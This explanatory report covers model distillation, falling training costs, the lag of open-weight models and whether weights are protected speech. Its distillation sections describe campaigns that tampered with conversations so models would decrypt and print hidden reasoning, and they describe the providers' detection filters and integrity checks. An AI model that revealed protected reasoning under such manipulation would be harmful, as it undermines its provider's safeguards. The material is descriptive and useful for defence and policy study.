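A model's answers can't look random, because customers pay for the ability those answers show. The provider can reveal less, for instance by hiding the model's reasoning, but some customers want to see it.

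OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a case from July 2026 in which the operators wanted the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from customers. They manipulated their conversations with the model until it repeated the hidden text. They did this without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database, so perfect security around the weights would not have stopped them.

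### What imitators have managed

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a student model called Alpaca. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then spent less than $100 training the smallest LLaMA model on them. Alpaca's answers read much like those of OpenAI's model, and for a few months it seemed that anyone could copy a leading model for less than $600.

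*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested this by training students of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But tests of factual accuracy, programming and problem solving showed that the students had closed little of the gap. They had learned ChatGPT's style, which was enough to impress the raters. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

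That result is now a poor guide to what distillation can do. The students were small, and most of their examples contained answers without much of the reasoning behind them. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a much more successful experiment along with its R1 model. It used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them worked reasoning that it had filtered for quality, and trained smaller models from other developers on the text. One was a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series. For comparison, DeepSeek also gave the same base model a long course of reinforcement learning without a teacher. These are the scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students:

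| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's examples | 72.6% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% |

DeepSeek owned R1 and could have used its full output probabilities for distillation, but it used only R1's text, so an outsider who could see R1's reasoning could have done much the same. The result is strong evidence that a model can learn real mathematical skill from another model's written reasoning. It is weaker evidence for skills that are harder to check, since DeepSeek could automatically discard wrong answers to mathematics problems.

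In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple trained many pairs of teacher and student models, of up to 12.6 billion weights each, to find out when distillation beats ordinary training. It did when the teacher already existed, but the advantage disappeared once the student had enough data and computing power of its own. If the developer had to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training was generally the better use of money. A stronger teacher could even produce a worse student if the student was too weak to imitate it. A company that queries a rival's model benefits from having an existing teacher, because the rival has already paid to train it. But the students in the study learned from their teachers' full output probabilities, so the exact results may not carry over to students that learn only from a teacher's text.

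More recent experiments come from companies that want to stop distillation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports one that Anthropic published in October 2026. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar difference in programming and defensive security work. OpenAI's students also had a little reinforcement learning after training on the teacher's text.

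These comparisons are good evidence that hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective. They are much weaker evidence of how much a student gains from having a teacher at all. Measuring that would require the same student's score without a teacher. A model that scored 71.8 per cent would still be useful for programming.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating possible distillation soon after R1 came out, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google later reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning.

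Anthropic made the first detailed public accusation in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added more cases in September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Zhipu and Xiaomi among the companies involved. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, ran from May to July and reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

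| Company accused | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, programming, images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming, use of tools |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | Reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and mixed it with ordinary requests. Tens of thousands of variations on a prompt, all aimed at the same skill, looked suspicious even though a single one might have seemed harmless. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

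Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account details that matched the public profiles of staff, and reports from other firms. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February post to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. The details are specific enough to make large-scale querying very plausible, but they are much weaker evidence of what the companies gained from it.

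Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and suspects that a small team ran them without much of the company knowing. He takes the other two campaigns more seriously. But the number of exchanges is a crude measure of how much a student model will improve. DeepSeek's own students improved a great deal from 800,000 carefully chosen examples, and researchers have seen many cases where a teacher's answers unexpectedly made a student worse.

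### What the answers cost

Suppose each of the 16 million answers in the February accusation was 2,000 tokens long, and the companies paid $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good hosted model:

```
16 million × 2,000          = 32 billion tokens
32,000 million-token lots × $15 = $480,000
```

That is about a third of 1 per cent of the estimated $140 million cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. The text would take up roughly 130 gigabytes, so the buyers could pass it on as easily as a set of leaked weights.

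The answers were probably longer than this, because programming agents write a lot of reasoning and code. Interconnects gives a guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, which would cost about $2.3 million to $6 million at the same price. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost $4.5 million at 2,000 tokens each and $23 million to $57 million at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. These figures exclude the charge for input text, which can be considerable when an agent rereads a large program. They also assume that everyone paid full price, but ClawBeat mentions stolen credit cards and access keys.

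Training on the answers costs less than buying them. By the 6ND rule, one pass of training on 32 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^21 operations for a student model with 37 billion active weights, as many as DeepSeek-V3. At the rates used for the $140 million run, that costs about $10,000. Training on 400 billion tokens would cost about $125,000. Developers try several mixtures of data and usually train on the best examples more than once, so the real bill would be several times higher, but still small.

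### What the student must supply

The answers cost little because the student has already learned nearly everything else. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers its developer can collect and how much computing power is available to train it.

Most of that computing power goes into the base model. DeepSeek-V3 was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 460 times as many as the 32 billion in the lower estimate. The Qwen model that did so well with R1's examples had been pre-trained on about 18 trillion. By the 6ND rule, that took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than V3's pre-training. DeepSeek didn't have to pay for it because Alibaba had released the weights. So a company that could never afford pre-training can download a strong base model, then buy a few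 billion tokens from a stronger model to train it on.

The student also needs its own reinforcement learning. Imitation teaches it to continue from text the teacher wrote, which contains few of the mistakes the student will make. On a long task, one wrong step can leave the student in a situation its examples never covered, so it has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, and that another model can't do it for the student.

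A teacher model can still help by writing practice tasks and marking the student's attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for marking. For skills that an ordinary program can't mark, such as judging whether an essay makes sense, a good marker may help more than a collection of good answers. But the developer has to run the student many times on its own chips.

This probably explains why the student's own resources matter more now than in 2023, when post-training consisted mostly of imitating good answers. It also limits who can use distillation to approach the frontier. MiniMax and Alibaba already had strong models and experienced engineers. A criminal group with $480,000 worth of Claude's answers and a downloaded base model could make that model better at a particular job, which may be dangerous enough, but the model would not match Claude overall.

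### Hiding the reasoning

Since exact reasoning makes the best training material, the companies have concentrated on protecting it. Anthropic sends Claude's reasoning to software customers in encrypted form, so that they can return it with their next message and Claude can continue from it. Distillers had found ways to make Claude decrypt and print the reasoning by tampering with the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the system now checks that the conversation leading up to a piece of reasoning is unchanged. If it has changed, the system returns an error or, if the customer prefers, continues without that reasoning. On several models, the check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, but on the newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone.

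Anthropic also runs a filter that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts with repeated attempts and, since 24 September, has charged them for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the defenses together reduce the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI reports a larger improvement on a narrower measure. According to O'Shei, attempts in OpenAI's internal tests to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

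Even a 99 per cent reduction may leave enough exchanges to be useful. If it applied evenly to a campaign as large as Alibaba's, about 1.5 million exchanges would get through, nearly twice as many as the examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. A 90 per cent reduction would leave 15 million. The remaining exchanges would be less conveniently selected than DeepSeek's examples, and each would cost more to get. But distillers who can't see the reasoning can still record final answers and summaries, or have another model write plausible steps to the same answer. They can also turn to a provider with weaker defences, which is why Anthropic has urged other companies to adopt similar measures.

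The defences also cause problems for honest customers. Some developers have to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation for good reasons, such as shortening it. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it to catch an agent going wrong before it deletes something important. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens. A company short of money might decide to keep such customers.

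### How much distillation explains

In a statement of 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, argued that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says distillation is one of the things helping China remain "an even faster follower".

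Nothing in the mathematics of distillation prevents a student model from surpassing its teacher. Perfect imitation would only make the student equal, but a developer can also discard the teacher's wrong answers, combine several teachers and then add reinforcement learning. Lambert says Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company. He thinks it possible but unlikely that a Chinese company will surpass the best American models this way.

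Timing is a better argument for Amodei's view. Outsiders can query only released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. Collecting the answers may take days, but filtering them, training the student and testing it take longer, and meanwhile the teacher's developer works on newer models. In its September report, Anthropic said only one of the distillation cases involved its most powerful class of models, Fable and Mythos. The other distillers were copying models already some way behind the frontier.

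In Interconnects, Lambert disputes how much the distillers gained. He thinks distillation from American models helps, sometimes a lot for a skill that a company has not yet learned to train, but is not crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. He credits them with excellent reinforcement learning systems and with research into how to use other models' answers, which is itself difficult. He says Chinese companies buy answers partly because they can't get enough chips to generate their own data, and that poorly funded American researchers do the same. He also thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation.

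This dispute affects how to interpret the success of Chinese models. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 set off the July debate according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, was one of the companies Anthropic had accused in February. Even by Lambert's higher estimate of their length, the 3.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot would amount to at most 85 billion tokens. That is far too little to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion weights, but it could have noticeably improved the model's programming. In October, Anthropic said that Zhipu had distilled the hacking skills of leading American models. If so, Zhipu's claim to have come close to Mythos at finding security bugs is weaker evidence that a competitor can catch up independently.

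Others see nothing wrong with the practice itself. Anthropic, in its February post, called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Some critics add that companies which trained on other people's books are in no position to complain. The blogger thezvi rejects that argument in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, distinguishing between learning from answers already in circulation and opening thousands of accounts under false pretences to produce new ones. A court could reasonably draw that distinction, but how a developer obtained an answer doesn't change how much a student model learns from it.

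The October defences may provide better evidence of how much distillation mattered. If Chinese models owe their position largely to distillation from American ones, they should fall further behind as less American reasoning is available to train on, especially in programming and tool use. If the gap stays the same, Lambert is probably closer to the truth. The comparison will be imperfect, because distillers can switch to other teachers and developers keep finding cheaper ways to train without one.

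## How fast the same capability gets cheaper to train

Even a developer with no stronger model to learn from pays less every year for the same capability, because chips get cheaper and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. The cost gap around a frontier model would therefore shrink even if nobody leaked, published or distilled the model. The rate is uncertain, with estimates ranging from about twofold to tenfold a year. At those rates, a hundredfold gap would take between two and almost seven years to close.

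### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and programmers have been training models of the same ability ever since, which gives an unusually clean series of prices. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, compares the original run with one that used nanochat, his own training program:

```
2019: 32 TPU v3 machines × 168 hours  × $8  = about $43,000
2026:  1 H100 machine    × 3.04 hours × $24 = about $73
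```

The 2026 model differs from GPT-2 but scores slightly higher on average across 22 tests. Karpathy wrote in a summary, reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), that the price of training had fallen almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Later changes cut the training time to 2.76 hours, according to nanochat documentation on Mintlify. A run of that length would cost about $66.

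Cheaper computing accounts for a small part of the fall in training cost. In 2019, $8 bought an hour on a board of four Google TPU chips, which Karpathy counts as one chip. The board could do at most 4.2 × 10^14 operations per second, while the eight H100s in the 2026 machine can together do at most 7.9 × 10^15. A dollar therefore bought about six times as many operations in 2026. The rest of the fall, a factor of nearly 100, came from improvements such as a better rule for adjusting the weights, cleaner training text and code that uses the chips more efficiently.

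Hardware accounts for more of the fall in training cost when its contribution is estimated from a longer trend. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. At that rate, performance per dollar rises elevenfold over seven years, which leaves about fiftyfold for better methods. Either way, methods improved by only 1.8- or 1.9-fold a year.

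Training costs may fall faster than that for frontier models. Karpathy's run used less than 10^20 operations, about a millionth as many as a run of 10^26, and most people who work on models that small are hobbyists and students. Karpathy thinks further savings are quite possible.

### Putting every model on one scale

Nobody retrains GPT-4 for fun, so researchers have to estimate progress at the frontier from test scores. A single test covers too short a period, because GPT-2 would score zero on today's hardest mathematics problems and today's models get nearly everything right on the tests of 2019. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a number for its capability and each test a number for its difficulty, and chose the numbers that best fitted this formula:

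score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The curve S rises from 0 to 100 per cent and passes 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty. Its slope differs from test to test. The fitted numbers can be used to compare two models that never took the same test.

The next step is to separate better methods from bigger training runs. Ho and colleagues assumed that capability grows with the logarithm of training compute:

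capability = k × ln(operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Three such families, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. They could then work out b for every other model, and among the leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and capability stays the same, ln(operations) has to fall:

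```
0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77
e^1.77        = 5.9
```

After a year, then, a developer can reach the same capability with about a sixth of the computation.

The weak point is k, which rests on twelve models from one company. The LLaMA 1 family implies a fivefold improvement a year, LLaMA 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, they got about ninefold. Sixfold is a sensible central figure, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

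The sixfold figure also measures only the reduction in computation. If chips keep doubling in performance per dollar every two years, each unit of computation also gets cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year, and the dollar cost of training falls about 8.5-fold a year.

Other estimates are lower. A forum post, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), guessed about 4.5-fold a year for skills such as programming and somewhat less than threefold for predicting text. It attributed the difference partly to reinforcement learning, which improves a model's work without making it much better at predicting the next word.

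### Gains that need a large run

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain. They replaced components of a small modern network with older equivalents and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Improvements measured by other researchers accounted for less than another tenfold, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

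Much of the missing factor seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017 and replaced the older LSTM. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. Better rules for dividing computation between a larger network and more text also helped most in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

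The 2024 study looked for this kind of effect and found it negligible. But it relied on historical models, and newer models usually had both better methods and more computing power, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Controlled experiments are better evidence that scale matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters at 10^26 operations, because the largest network in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs and considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm does not help a developer who lacks the computing power to use it.

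*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how this can inflate an estimate. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the company's methods appear to have improved 3.3-fold. But if it used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods might match the resulting smaller model with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold improvement. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from the first calculation.

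Davidson wants to know how fast AI could improve itself with a fixed supply of chips, and he thinks the distortion is small if companies measure their progress every few months. The distortion could be much larger for a follower who trains a model years later with a hundredth of the leader's budget. Such a small run benefits less from methods that work well only in large runs. This may be one reason the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen at a slower rate than those estimated for frontier models.

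### What Anthropic disclosed

The newest evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, meaning their prediction error before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published OpenAI's figures two weeks earlier and proposed that companies use them to set common limits on their progress.

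Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, many of them much less. In the same post, he wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

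If he is right, the final run for a leading model can cost less than the $140 million estimated earlier for 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) treated the news as a serious problem for agreements that rely on monitoring large computers. But "most" may leave out the models that matter here. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He guesses about 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5.

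Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominated goes somewhat further than Ho and colleagues' data support. They found that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year and that better methods alone would have given about 0.3, just over half. But Kaplan knows how much computation Anthropic used, which outsiders have to estimate. Ho and colleagues' data also ended in 2025, and progress may have changed since.

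There are signs that the cost of training a model to a given capability has begun to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast. A lower loss can come from a larger run as well as a better method, so this does not directly show that costs are falling faster. Improvement in capability scores has not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

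Models with similar pretraining loss often differ in capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because of further training. An estimate based on loss alone would have missed that improvement, which a follower could also use.

### How long cost keeps a capability out of reach

Suppose that training a model with some capability costs C today, that a follower can spend B, and that the cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the cost is C ÷ g^t. The follower can afford it when that equals B:

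t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(g)

If C is $200 million, the wait in years is:

| Follower's budget | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| $2 million | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| $20,000 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

A shortcut such as distillation reduces C. If it cuts C to a tenth, a follower with $2 million waits half as long, the same time a follower with $20 million would have waited without the shortcut. The follower with $20,000 saves the same number of years, but that is only a quarter of its wait.

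Because the formula uses logarithms, an error in the starting cost C changes the result only slightly, and much less than an error in g does. At g = 6, doubling C to $400 million adds less than five months.

The value of g probably won't stay constant either. An independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If training costs also began to fall twice as fast, so that ln(g) doubled, every wait in the table would halve. But the easiest savings may run out, and gains that depend on large training runs will help small developers trying to catch up less. No one knows the minimum computation a given capability requires.

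The follower also needs to know the better methods. Leading companies keep many of them secret, and Pilz and colleagues think these methods spread mainly through employees who change jobs. A follower who gets each method two years late waits about two years longer than the table shows. Suitable data may be even harder to get. C also covers only the final training run, not the experiments a follower might have to repeat.

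Other errors make the table overstate how long followers must wait. Their budgets can grow. At g = 6, a follower that starts with $2 million and doubles its budget every year waits about 1.9 years instead of 2.6. A follower that wants one dangerous skill also may not need everything else that the $200 million paid for.

The formula also assumes that the follower must train its own model. If someone else publishes equally capable weights, the follower's wait ends that day, whatever its budget.

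### Cheaper for followers and leaders alike

Falling costs do not necessarily help followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which reaching a given level of performance takes less money each year. In one of their examples, training a model to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test of recognising objects in photographs cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same money buys a better model each year, including for the richest developer.

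They illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. As training gets cheaper, the large investor reaches a new capability first. The company can afford it later and the individual later still, but by then the large investor has reached a better one. So any given capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, while the large investor can still keep its lead.

The delay formula also gives the size of that advantage. If a leader spends $200 million on each run and a rival spends $20 million, then at g = 6 the rival stays 1.3 years behind. If the leader's spending grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the largest runs, while the rival's stays flat, the gap widens by about six months every year.

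A ceiling on useful performance would change this. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain and everyone else has caught up. General-purpose models do not seem close to a ceiling, though particular skills may reach one sooner.

Pilz and colleagues think the absolute level of dangerous capabilities matters, as well as the lead one developer has over others. A company with the best model might use it to find and fix software bugs before others can exploit them with weaker models. A lead helps less in biology, where a cure may be hard to find even with a better model.

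### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models by taking the best one and asking when a closed model first scored as well.

| Measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of capabilities, average | about 4 months |
| Length of task that models can complete | about 4.4 months |
| Average over 18 tests by Artificial Analysis | just under 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
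| Amazon's Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The top two figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Epoch AI's index uses the method of Ho and colleagues. Mozilla did its own calculation of the lag in task length, using data from the evaluator METR. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its own estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

The figure for 18 tests comes from *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026), a June blog post by a founder of the AI company Doubleword. Dborin noticed that the lag had been shrinking steadily since 2024 on Artificial Analysis' headline index, and that a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. He was sceptical of this projection because the average over the separate tests had hardly moved. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo on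 3 December and found that the best open model was still three months behind.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of tests is fair to every generation of models. They still consider Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 capable of much of the programming work that made Anthropic rich, and they say hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

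The measured lag also excludes unreleased models. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, and Fable 5.2, its best model on sale, scored 179.4. Fable's score had risen by about ten points over the summer, so the difference represents perhaps two months of progress. Open models are probably five or six months behind the best models, including unreleased ones.

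A lag of four months is surprisingly short. At g = 6, it would mean the open model cost more than half as much to train as the closed model it matched. Perhaps the budgets for final runs are closer than they look, which would fit Kaplan's figures. Distillation could also explain the short lag, because it gives followers a saving that g doesn't include.

The lag matters more to a poorly funded follower than the waiting times in the table. By that table, somebody with $2 million would have to wait two to four years to train a model like today's best. In practice, they can wait a few months for Moonshot or Zhipu to train one and publish the weights, and then they need only enough money to run it. How long cost keeps a capability out of reach therefore depends mainly on the richest developer willing to publish the weights.

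### Two attempts to buy time

OpenAI tried delaying the release of GPT-2, hoping to give researchers time to study the risks. In February 2019 it published only a small version and withheld the largest, saying that people might use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November.

By then two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a model of the same size. They released it in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement, and put the cost at roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. That is slightly more than Karpathy's estimate for the original, so they did not have to wait for the price to fall, and the formula gives a delay of zero. Keeping the recipe secret delayed these two capable outsiders by about half a year, which went on things such as deciding to try, collecting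 similar text (OpenAI had kept its own collection private) and getting the code to work.

Rivals faced a much larger cost barrier to matching Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software bugs. Within about three months, Zhipu claimed to have come close to Mythos at finding bugs, but the comparison was Zhipu's own, and distillation may have helped.

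Independent scores suggest a longer delay. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was out by late August, so those closed models date from about February at the latest. Mythos Preview appeared after that, so open models had probably not matched it by the end of the summer. If the same lag held, an open model would have matched it in October or November. Anthropic's restriction would then have given defenders about half a year to find and fix bugs before anyone could download a model as good at exploiting them.

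## Whether weights are protected speech, as cipher code may be

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to hold their models back. If the US government instead ordered a developer not to publish weights, the developer could sue under the First Amendment, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". The legal argument that mathematics may not be banned rests mostly on encryption cases from around 2000, which programmers remember by the slogan "code is speech". No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech too.

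Judges start by asking whether the First Amendment applies at all. Kicking someone expresses anger, but it isn't speech in the legal sense. If the amendment does apply, the government can still win, and what it must show depends on the kind of rule:

| How a court sees the rule | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| It restricts something other than speech | Very little |
| It restricts speech because of what the speech does, whatever its message (intermediate scrutiny) | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and not much more restriction than the aim requires |
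| It restricts speech because of its content (strict scrutiny) | A compelling aim and a narrowly drawn rule |
| It forbids a publication in advance (prior restraint) | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm |

### What the encryption cases decided

Daniel Bernstein, the graduate student who sued over the export rules, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish the program or even the paper describing it. He won in the district court and again in 1999 in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that the appeals judges limited their ruling to source code, the text that programmers write and read. Cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations.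 The judges expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer translates source code into before running it. Later that year the court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the rehearing never took place, so the best-known ruling that code can be speech has no legal force.

Peter Junger, the law professor who had asked the Commerce Department to classify his programs, won a broader ruling from the Sixth Circuit in 2000. In *Junger v. Daley* the court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange "information and ideas about computer programming". The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The judges left the lower court to decide whether the export rules were justified despite that protection.

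*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) arose from the film industry's lawsuit over DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit held that whether code is speech depends on who receives it. It ruled that commands to a computer are never speech, that a program given to an ordinary user may or may not be, and that code one programmer passes to another is. The court included object code in this last category because a trained person can learn something from it. It still upheld the ban on distributing DeCSS because the ban applied to the program's ability to decrypt DVDs, which the court held was not speech.

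So none of the three cases left a standing appeals court decision that strikes down a control on code. They support the claim that a government must justify such a control, which is much weaker than the claim that it is forbidden to impose one.

### Printable guns

A newer ruling gives code less protection. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who aren't licensed gun manufacturers. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the Third Circuit that code can be speech, but that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The company lost because it had described its files too vaguely for the judges to tell whether they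 were purely functional, and had turned down a chance to add details.

Krause rejects the comparison of code to a musical score, because code can make a machine do something, whereas nobody has a purely functional use for a score. She borrows law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, but that doesn't make it speech.

The decision binds federal courts only in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) notes that it also helps technology companies that can persuade a judge that their code is expressive. The Third Circuit refused to reconsider the decision in April (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court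 to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only if the code is expressive in some further way. The court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can ask for a response (Edwards, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, 2026), so the request is little indication of whether the court will take the case. If it does, the ruling could matter more for weights than any of the encryption cases.

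### The case against protecting weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, generally supports open models. He wrote his article because a group of civil-society organisations and academics had told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, that courts might find export controls on weights unconstitutional. He thinks they misread the encryption cases, because people use source code to explain ideas to one another but hardly anyone uses weights that way. To illustrate the difference, his article prints a toy model's readable code next to a list of weights, which even an expert could not interpret.

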